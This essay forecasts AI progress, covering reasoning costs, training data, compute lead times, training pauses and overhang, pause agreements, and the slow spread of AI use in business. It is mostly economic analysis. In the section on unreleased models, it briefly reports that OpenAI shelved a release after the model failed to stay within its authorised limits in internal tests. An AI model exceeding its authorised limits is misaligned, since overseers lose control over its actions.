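Every intermediate step that a reasoning model writes out uses computing power. Ord compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude, one trained to reason and one not. With answers of the same length, the reasoning version was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from writing answers about 30 times as long. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for the longer answers each time the model runs.

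METR's time horizons include some of this effect. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, METR let o3 read and write about 16 million tokens, or pieces of words, on each task when it measured the model's horizon at about an hour and a half. Allowing more tokens can keep lengthening the measured horizon until the model stops using them or costs more than hiring a person. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, hiring a person for a 12-hour task costs at least $600. If an AI system did the task for $20, developers could spend 30 times as much on it before it lost its price advantage.

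Epoch AI agrees that new capabilities often arrive at a high cost per task, but finds that the cost then falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed five million. Each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Benchmarks may overstate some of the savings, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on them than in other work.

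If costs do fall that fast, spending 30 times as much per task brings a capability forward by about one and a half to two years, after which the same capability would be available at the old price. Repeating the gain would require another increase in cost per task. A forecaster can reduce the distortion by tracking the best performance available at a fixed cost, say $20 a task, as well as the best performance at any price.

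Ord worries that developers may be losing the ability to use more compute to make models more intelligent, and may only be able to give them more time to think. Epoch AI mentions some evidence against this. The difficulty of the problems that models can solve without writing out any steps seems to be growing exponentially, and reinforcement learning does not seem to be the cause. If that continues, models could solve today's problems with much shorter answers.

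### Text and its substitutes

Training compute is proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. The Chinchilla rule is to increase both equally, so if compute grows fourfold each year, data must double each year. In 2025, Alibaba said it had trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 670 trillion tokens. Starting from Alibaba's figure, training data would reach that total after 4.2 doublings, in about 2029.

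This date depends heavily on the quality of the text. If only a tenth of it is worth using, the stock runs out 3.3 years earlier, in 2026. Experiments on smaller datasets suggest that developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, which would add 2.3 years. Web text is likely to grow by half by 2030, but that adds only about seven months. Developers can also train on images, sound and video, and Epoch AI estimated that all this data would provide the equivalent of between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The high estimate would allow more than 3,000 times as much training compute as the low one, so the data stock alone does not give a usable date for a slowdown.

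Constantin reports that the AI100 panel thinks developers are already running short of new, high-quality data. AI models can produce more text, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that this synthetic data still does not replace real data in pre-training. It also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the datasets behind several of their largest models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies have run out of good text and found a workaround, or have not yet run out.

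Developers have had more success with data for reinforcement learning, which consists of tasks and a way to grade the results, often in a simulated workplace or programming project called an environment. Scale AI, which supplies training data to Meta, Apple and Google DeepMind, now works mostly on reinforcement learning, according to *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026). The improvement in Xiaomi's models came from reinforcement learning, supported by a system that produced programming tasks in bulk.

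In programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning environments have made up for some of the shortage of text. They are unlikely to cover as many subjects as ordinary text does. In 2025, Epoch AI also warned that developers might struggle to find or create enough varied and difficult problems to keep expanding reinforcement learning.

### When one source of progress replaces another

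In late 2024, many news reports claimed that larger pre-training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came only from later training. The best ECI score rose about 15 points a year during this period, nearly twice as fast as before, so a forecast of a general slowdown based on the pause in pre-training would have been wrong.

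The pause may have been temporary. In late 2025, the AI news publication Transformer attributed it to a shortage of chips and to the cheaper gains available from reasoning. A pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's, would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, did not expect a run that large until 2027. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training. The AI Index also finds that training compute has continued to rise despite the supposed wall of 2024.

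This history supports the argument that progress can stay on trend even as each source of it levels off. Reinforcement learning and longer answers replaced pre-training as the main source of gains, and larger pre-training runs may become the main source again. The AI100 panel similarly thinks scaling is reaching its limits, but expects the next phase of progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

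But there have been too few large steps to show how often they arrive. Suppose they come at random at a steady average rate, and that large-scale pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer answers count as three steps in the seven years since 2019. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average rate would then run from about one step every 11 years to one every ten months. Even if the true average is three steps in seven years, there is a 28% chance that none will arrive in the next three years. Reinforcement learning and longer answers arrived together and depend on each other, so it would be reasonable to count them as one step, making the estimate even less certain.

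Many past steps were also changes in how developers used a rapidly growing supply of computing power. Developers could expand reinforcement learning without cutting pre-training because their total compute was growing fourfold a year. If that growth fell to 1.4-fold a year, a developer that wanted more compute for a new method would have to take most of it from an existing one. New ideas would still help, but based on the equations for algorithmic progress, researchers would probably find them more slowly with less compute for experiments.

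So there is less reason to expect AI progress to slow in the next two years than after 2028. Until then, developers can still take a larger share of the world's chips, return to larger pre-training runs and spend more per task. After that, they would need new methods to make up for slower growth in nearly everything else. Temporary sources also kept American economic growth steady for decades, but productivity has grown more slowly since about 2003. Jones does not attribute this slowdown to schooling alone.

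The past year's results do not yet show which of the two views is right. In September 2026 the ECI still showed a rise of 14 points a year, although reinforcement learning had probably caught up with pre-training at several leading developers by then. But that estimate covers two years, so a slowdown in the last few months would barely affect it. Ord's forecast also allowed for one or two more jumps.

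A clearer test would need developers to publish how they divide their training compute. If the share for reinforcement learning has stopped rising and progress at a fixed cost per task stays on trend for another year or two, other sources of progress are replacing the growth in that share. If progress stays on trend only when models can spend more on each task, it depends on a step that will run out. The hardest test of whether new steps will keep arriving comes when growth in total compute slows. Algorithmic progress could take a couple of years to adjust to that slowdown, so a forecaster would have to wait before concluding that new methods had made up the difference.

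## How much further progress is already committed?

A slowdown in spending on compute would not affect AI models immediately, because companies order chips and data centres long before they use them. Developers also have trained models that they have not released, and nobody has yet found the best ways to use the released ones. Some progress would therefore continue even if companies made no new commitments, though much of it depends on decisions that companies can still reverse.

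### From an order to a released model

Chip designers such as Nvidia reserve factory capacity in advance. According to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, they have to decide what they need up to 12 months before delivery. They can pay a large premium for a rush order, but the manufacturer doesn't guarantee it. Epoch AI estimates that factories make an AI chip's main processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. A later step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor to stacks of fast memory.

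Memory is especially scarce. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. Packaging capacity is also short. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that the market research firm TrendForce expects this shortage to ease slightly by 2027, partly because the manufacturer TSMC plans to expand its packaging capacity by more than 60%.

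The chips also need a building and electricity. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, while the average wait for power is four years. Some developers are much faster. At the large sites that Epoch AI tracks, one gigawatt of capacity takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction. Epoch AI assumes that installing and connecting the equipment takes 150 days after the roof is finished.

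Then the developer has to train a model. Epoch AI finds that training runs for the largest language models have grown 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, faster than the 20% a year in its other estimate. It expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. A longer run does more computing but has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, the value of a run of length T is proportional to:

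T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and that hardware improves 1.35-fold each year for the same money. That gives r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, so the best length is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Reserving chips | up to 12 months before delivery |
| Making the processor, adding memory and packaging | about 4 of those 12 months |
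| Building the shell of a data centre | 18 to 24 months |
| Installing and connecting equipment | about 5 months |
| Waiting for power | 4 years on average in the US |
| Training | up to about 9 months |
| Testing and release | weeks to months |

Several stages overlap, so the total time is shorter than their sum. If a company orders chips today for a finished building with power, waits 12 months for them, trains for six and tests for two, it can release the model in 20 months. If it must first spend 29 months building and equipping the site, and orders the chips during that time, the release is about three years away.

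### What existing orders add up to

Suppose a company's stock of compute grows by a factor g each year, and each unit takes L years from order to use. Anything the company orders from now on will arrive after L years at the earliest, so everything it adds before then must already be on order. If the stock stays on trend:

stock after L years = today's stock × g^L

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute, measured in dollars, was growing 2.2-fold a year. With a lead time of two years, existing orders would take the stock to 4.8 times its present size (2.2²). Since a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before, computing power would grow about 3.1-fold a year, or 9.5-fold over the two years.

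By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, a 9.5-fold increase in training compute lengthens time horizons about 2.8-fold, or one and a half doublings. Two years at the old pace of one doubling every seven months would bring nearly three and a half doublings, and two years at the recent four-month pace would bring six. To match either pace, better algorithms would have to supply the rest, although researchers would use some of the new chips to find them.

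The rule assumes that the trend continues, so it can't show that the orders exist, but forecasters can check order books. If compute is going to grow 2.2-fold a year for two more years, companies should already have ordered almost four times as much as they have installed. If they have ordered much less, the forecast is too high or the lead time is shorter than assumed.

The answer also depends on which inputs have been ordered. At the same growth rate, chips ordered one year ahead would bring a company's stock of compute to 2.2 times its present size, and buildings started two years ahead would have room for 4.8 times the present stock. Power requested four years ahead would have to be enough for 23 times the present stock, if the power needed per dollar of compute stayed constant. Since compute requires chips, buildings and power, only the growth to 2.2 times the present stock is fully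 on order. The company can still decide not to buy chips for the remaining building space.

### Do bigger projects have to take longer?

Larger projects have longer lead times, with each tenfold increase in spending adding roughly a year. Epoch AI notes that a developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion worth. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. At $300 billion, the chip industry would need new factories, which take four to five years.

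Epoch also thinks investors will fund expansion in stages, because they don't know whether AI will earn enough to justify the cost. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. If investors wait to see the returns on one stage before paying for the next, longer lead times also delay their decisions.

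At 2.2-fold yearly growth, OpenAI's $15 billion worth of compute would reach a trillion dollars in 5.3 years, around 2030. Epoch expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. A delay that long depends on investors waiting for each stage to finish before ordering the next. Suppose each stage multiplies the stock by 2.2, the first takes a year, and lead times grow by a year with each tenfold increase in the stock. A tenfold increase takes 2.9 stages, so each stage takes about four months longer than the last. The first five stages take 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years, and the stock reaches a trillion dollars after 9.3 years, in late 2034. If investors order the next stage without waiting, the delay is less than two years, because growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases.

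The one-year figure is uncertain. Epoch's own estimate is eight months per tenfold increase, and it says four months is plausible. With four months, the same calculation gives early 2032.

So far, investors do not seem to be waiting for returns before spending more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend 77% more in 2026 than in 2025, before many of their recently started sites could show a return. According to Culpium, Nvidia's finance chief said early in 2026 that the company had enough inventory and supply commitments to meet future demand, including shipments into 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

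These figures don't yet refute Epoch's argument. Many of the sites that opened in 2026 were planned before Epoch made the argument, and in the calculation above, the path with waiting is only four months behind the trend in late 2027 and doesn't fall a year behind until 2029. Spending plans for 2027 and 2028 will therefore be better evidence of whether investors are waiting than the sites opening now.

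Companies may also find ways to build faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days and expected its much larger successor to take about a year. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite monitoring of 138 projects, reports that construction times have fallen by five months. SynMax sells this kind of analysis, and the finding covers only projects that broke ground, so it leaves out any time spent finding land or waiting for permission to build.

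### Orders that arrive late or never

Many data centres open late. The research firm Sightline Climate found that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 missed its target date, according to Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 to slip into 2027 or later. Shortages of transformers, switchgear and generators now affect schedules more than design or financing do.

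Some of these projects were never firm commitments. SemiAnalysis warns that new developers often announce enormous sites with ambitious opening dates to attract publicity, sometimes before ordering the equipment with the longest delivery times. Getting from buying land to delivering a data centre can take more than four years. One developer, Energy Abundance, announced a five-gigawatt campus called Data City and said 300 megawatts would open in 2026. A forecaster who counts announcements like this as orders will overestimate the committed compute and later wrongly attribute the shortfall to delays.

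Even large delays have a limited effect while orders are growing quickly. If 40% of each year's deliveries start arriving a year late, the company whose stock should rise 4.8-fold in two years still reaches 3.8 times its present stock, about four months behind schedule. If those deliveries never arrive, it reaches 3.3 times and is six months behind. The larger risk is that a fall in demand or a shortage of finance stops companies from placing new orders as well.

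Shortages also mean that a forecaster can't estimate total compute by adding up companies' plans. If memory suppliers have sold everything they can make until 2028, a developer that secures more memory leaves less for its competitors. Memory and packaging capacity are better guides to how much compute is coming worldwide than developers' announcements, which are more useful for predicting who will get it.

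### Models that developers have already trained

Developers can use their models for some time before releasing them to the public. Reuters reported that OpenAI was discussing the cyber capabilities of the unreleased GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, so the delay was at least 27 days. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by another model that it had not released, according to The Next Web. METR has also studied unreleased models at Anthropic.

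If time horizons double every four months, a three-month release delay means the best internal model has a horizon about 1.7 times as long as the best public one. A constant delay doesn't change the rate of public progress, but a growing delay slows it. If the delay grew from one month to four over a year, public models would advance by only nine months of internal progress in that year, and a forecaster using them would underestimate the internal rate by a quarter.

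A release can also fall through. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government might allow companies to automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them for that work, which reverses the usual order.

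Elicitation could add more, although how much is harder to estimate. The fivefold estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* comes from a 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues. At 3.1-fold yearly growth, OpenAI's stock of compute would take 17 months to grow that much. Newer results on ARC-AGI-3, where a software change tripled one model's score, suggest that large gains are still possible. But they come from one set of games in which remembering earlier reasoning helps a lot, and they can't be converted into an equivalent amount of training compute, so they don't show whether the fivefold estimate still holds for most tasks.

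A forecaster cannot simply add elicitation gains to the gains from chips on order. Many ways to get more from an existing model use extra computing on each task, and companies will need some of the new chips to provide it.

### What three kinds of pause would leave in place

The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could stop companies from training new frontier models by requiring them to use all their compute to serve outside customers. During such a pause, staff could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might generate training data to use afterwards. Customers would keep paying, so companies could keep buying chips.

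A pause in chip orders would have nearly the opposite effect. With a two-year lead time, the stock of chips would keep growing for two years as earlier orders arrived. If companies ordered nothing for one year and then resumed, the stock would stop growing in the third year and start again in the fourth, a year behind its old path. Companies would not build up unused compute, but researchers would keep finding better training methods.

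If a government stopped the use of new models instead, developers could still train them, and the gap between internal and public models would widen. Developers would lose revenue from those models, though, so they would probably cut chip orders eventually. The effect on computing power might not appear until after the pause ended.

### Would progress jump when training resumed?

Some people worry that a training pause would only postpone progress and then make it dangerously fast, because companies would resume with far more compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates how much of the lost time a developer would make up. In its scenario, a developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so with AI of a given ability,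 research speed doubles every twelve months.

If the developer pauses for P months at the start, it still has to do all the research it would otherwise have done in those months. The month T in which it finishes is given by:

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(P/12) − 1

| Length of pause | Time to finish after resuming | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months | – |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
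| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

After a three-year pause, the developer makes the same progress in a fifth of the time. It still finishes 21.6 months later than it would have without a pause, and in this model it never gets ahead of the path it would have followed. The pause gives more time before progress resumes but leaves less time to react afterwards.

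Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a more extreme case. In Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make runaway software progress about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed, progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

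With the weaker returns to compute in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the same increases would shorten a year to about five weeks and four days. Both calculations apply a simple rule to increases far larger than any researchers have tested. But even the weaker returns would leave governments little time to respond. Under Plan A, companies would also publish new algorithms they weren't allowed to use, and a company that broke the agreement could adopt them all at once.

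Forethought therefore leans towards stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories first, while allowing software to improve slowly. Governments could permit more construction later, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centres. Forethought is unsure, because software improvements leak more easily to secret projects, and because large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones that don't.

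The AI Futures Project acknowledges the danger, and Plan A includes arrangements for each country to destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks the agreement. The group thinks the danger matters less if only the United States pauses. It estimates that such a pause could last only about a year before China caught up, so less unused compute would accumulate.

### Evidence from other technologies

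There is little historical evidence that progress jumps to catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external stopped progress, the inputs kept improving, and progress then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Once racing teams could get jet engines, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

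AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent restrictions. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and scientists replaced it the next year with strict guidelines. During a ban, investors and skilled workers may leave for other fields, and inputs such as advanced chips may improve more slowly because AI is one of their main markets.

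That last objection is weaker when only training stops. Customers would still need chips to run existing models, and they might use those models more. But if the models stopped improving, companies might not keep more than doubling their chip purchases every year. When the pause ended, they would also have to take chips away from paying customers to use them for training. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* instead assumes that compute grows at the same rate during the pause, and that the developer immediately returns to using its usual share of compute for research afterward.

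AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* puts the likely outcome of ending a pause between a full return to the old path and growth that resumes at its old rate without catching up. The outcome also depends on whether a government lifts the limit suddenly or in stages. A limit that doubled every few months would let companies use their accumulated chips gradually, so the end of the pause need not cause a jump.

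### Why an agreement could have a time limit

Accumulated compute could threaten an agreement while it was still in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines two countries that agree to pause, one of them six months behind the other. The follower improves through its own research, at a speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader stops and the follower's own research speed stays constant:

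catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Learning from the leader slows as the gap narrows, because less remains to copy. In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to close its six-month gap. That gap stays the same while both countries keep to the agreement, but their stocks of compute continue to grow, so a secret research programme could go faster the later it started. If the follower started after one year of the agreement, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months. The longer the agreement lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a secret programme and restart its own research, even though neither country's models have changed.

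Inspectors can compensate by looking harder. If they make m discoveries a month on average, the chance that they find a secret programme within w months is:

chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−mw)

Halving the time available therefore requires twice as much monitoring for the same chance of discovery. In Gan's example, a 32% chance is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught loses the benefits of the agreement. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by cooperating. The agreement stops being worthwhile in month 19, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

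This date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 32, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 11. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so the two countries would never reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

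Gan presents the numbers as illustrative and has no evidence for how much each country would value control over AI. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive success. Yet in the same example, a leader that waits the full three years before restarting still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. If only reaching that level mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

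The response time shrinks whatever these values are, because compute keeps growing while capability stands still. If the countries also stopped adding compute, the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink. It would also start out longer than 12 months, because that figure includes growth in compute during the catch-up. The countries would then need to inspect chip factories and data centre construction as well as training.

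### The short pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, but not for long enough to test these models. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported.

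A company's stock of compute rises by only about 3% in two weeks if it grows 2.2-fold a year. If all progress had stopped for those two weeks and never caught up, the best ECI score would have ended up about half a point lower. Neither the ECI nor METR's time horizons can reliably detect such a small difference. The August pauses also covered only parts of each company's work, so researchers could continue with other projects. Neither steady progress afterwards nor a strong new model soon after would therefore show that a long pause is harmless or that accumulated compute had caused a jump.

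The pauses show that developers can stop expensive training at short notice when they think the risk is high enough. Forecasters who count the next model as committed because its training is under way should allow for the possibility of a pause.

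## How far does the use of AI lag behind its capability?

A released model can take years to change what businesses produce. Forecasters often merge four stages that happen at different times. First, a model becomes able to do a task in tests. A developer then has to build that capability into a product that ordinary users can afford and work with. Firms have to adopt the product, and only then can they produce more, or better, with the same labour and capital.

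Recent models have been released weeks or months after training. The delays after release are longer, and they may be lags, which shrink with time even if the models stop improving, or bottlenecks, which limit output until somebody removes them. The difference matters, but the two look much the same in early data.

### How factories came to use electricity

The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that electric motors drove only about 5% of factory machinery around 1900, two decades after the first central power stations opened. The share took roughly another two decades to reach half. David and Wright (1999) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that, for about three decades, US manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, while the electric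 share of factory power rose to nearly 80%.

Early on, owners mostly added electric motors to factories designed for steam or water power, using one motor to turn a shaft that drove a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the building and the work as they were. The larger gains came in the 1920s, when firms gave each machine its own motor. They no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

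Engineers had understood much of this potential long before, but replacing a factory that still worked didn't pay, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had little to do with electricity. By the early 1920s, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. Electrification therefore doesn't explain the whole surge.

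This history suggests that the largest gains from AI may come from reorganising work, and that firms may put this off while their old arrangements remain profitable. It doesn't imply a 40-year delay for AI, since an office can start using a chatbot without rebuilding its premises.

### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models a technology that needs heavy investment in intangibles such as new procedures and staff training. National accounts record the hours employees spend on this work but miss much of what it produces, so measured productivity growth is too low at first. It is too high later, when the new procedures raise output but are not counted as inputs.

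Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a year. It buys AI tools and assigns ten employees to redesign its work for two years, then five for a third year. The others become 10% more productive in the second year, 20% in the third and 30% in the fourth. In the last column, each year an employee spends on redesign counts as one unit of output, the amount they would otherwise have made.

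| Year | Employees on redesign | Measured output | Output including the redesign work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 99 | 109 |
| 3 | 5 | 114 | 119 |
| 4 | 0 | 130 | 130 |

After two years, measured output per employee is 1% lower than before, so a forecaster who extrapolated from that change would miss the eventual gain of 30%. A forecaster who began measuring in the first year would overestimate long-run growth. Measured output rises 44% over the next three years, but it then stays at 130 because the redesign is a one-off gain.

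Early data for a whole economy understate the effect further, because firms start at different times. If 5% of firms of equal size adopt each year, and each raises its output by 20% in equal steps over four years, total output is only 2.5% higher after four years. It would be 4% higher if adopters got their full gain at once, and 20% higher once every firm had reached its full gain.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues calculate that counting the missing investment associated with computer hardware and software would have put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. That correction is large, but it came after decades of computer use. A technology that will disappoint also brings high costs and little output in its first years, so a weak start is not evidence of a later boom.

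### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023. It first asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group. In November the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to 17.3%. Use had been growing by about a third of a point a month, which would account for less than one point of that seven-point jump.

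On the new question, growth has been steady but modest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 17% to 20% of firms between December and early May. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports a rise from 18% to 22% over eight months. Firms had roughly predicted this. In the winter survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, 18% of firms used AI and the expected share within six months was 22%. Firms' plans at the start of 2025 were also about right by June. Their stated plans may therefore predict AI use over the next six months better than extrapolating from AI capability does.

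Other surveys give much higher figures for the same period. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them:

| What the survey measures | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any function (Census) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI in their job | November 2025 | 41% |
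| Workers using it every day | November 2025 | 12% |
| Firms using AI according to executives, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 | 78% |

Allen thinks the surveys' results differ mainly because of whom they sample. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. But weighting the Census answers by employment, as the working paper does, only raises their figure from 18% to 32%, so most of the gap to 78% must have another cause. Allen suggests that Census respondents may report only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

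Short-run movements in these series are unreliable too. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that adoption had fallen sharply at the largest firms, and that daily use at work was nearly flat in one survey over the year to August. In the same survey three months later, daily use was up about a third from a year earlier. The Census share has grown since, so the apparent stall was either brief or mostly noise.

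### From adoption to earnings

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax was 37%, no higher than the year before. The J-curve would produce this pattern in the years of heavy investment, but so would agents that weren't much use, or competition that forced firms to pass their savings on to customers.

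*Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Japanese trade publication @IT summarised it in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, but 60% expected no effect. They evidently believe there is a lag, though a modest one. Their past six-month plans for adopting AI don't show how well they predict its results.

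Many firms have adopted AI without changing much about how they operate. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses that had taken part in its training programme, 86% used AI in 2026 but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These businesses are hardly typical, as the gap between their AI use and the Census figures shows. Still, they seem to resemble the factory owners who bolted motors onto old shafts, and if they do, much of the benefit could be yet to come.

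### More code, but few extra releases

Software is the best place to see where gains are lost, because developers leave a record at every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Adopting the full range of tools, up to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects worked on by 50%, and the number of finished releases by only 30%.

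The researchers also found that new apps had become more common overall in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but that total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. More of the new apps failed to find even a small audience. These apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

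Demirer and his co-authors explain the loss between commits and releases with a production model in which people have to finish what AI starts. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for human reviewing and testing. A simplified version with one step and equal weights shows how strong this is. If X is the amount of code and H the effective amount of human work after it, both starting at 1, then:

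output = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

| Code (X) | Human work (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

Writing 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more. This is a bottleneck rather than a lag, because waiting doesn't raise output. But if AI also doubled what people could do at the later steps, output would more than double. A forecaster who treats the 30% rise in releases as the lasting effect of coding tools is assuming that AI will stay bad at reviewing and testing.

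One company overcame the review bottleneck quite fast. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm for 28 months. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief asked staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues normally check before they are merged. In April 2026, ten months later, pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times their earlier level.

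Not all of that increase came from AI. The researchers compared each developer before and after adoption, relative to colleagues in the same month, and their preferred estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46-fold. This includes an immediate rise of about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest grew with use. That growth could reflect a lag, with developers needing months to learn the tools, but the models also improved over the same months, and the data can't separate the two effects. Two stricter methods gave much smaller estimates of the average effect, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows.

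The extra code doubled the load on each reviewer. The firm coped mainly by expanding automated review from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but it is a coarse measure of quality. Nobody measured whether customers got twice as much useful software.

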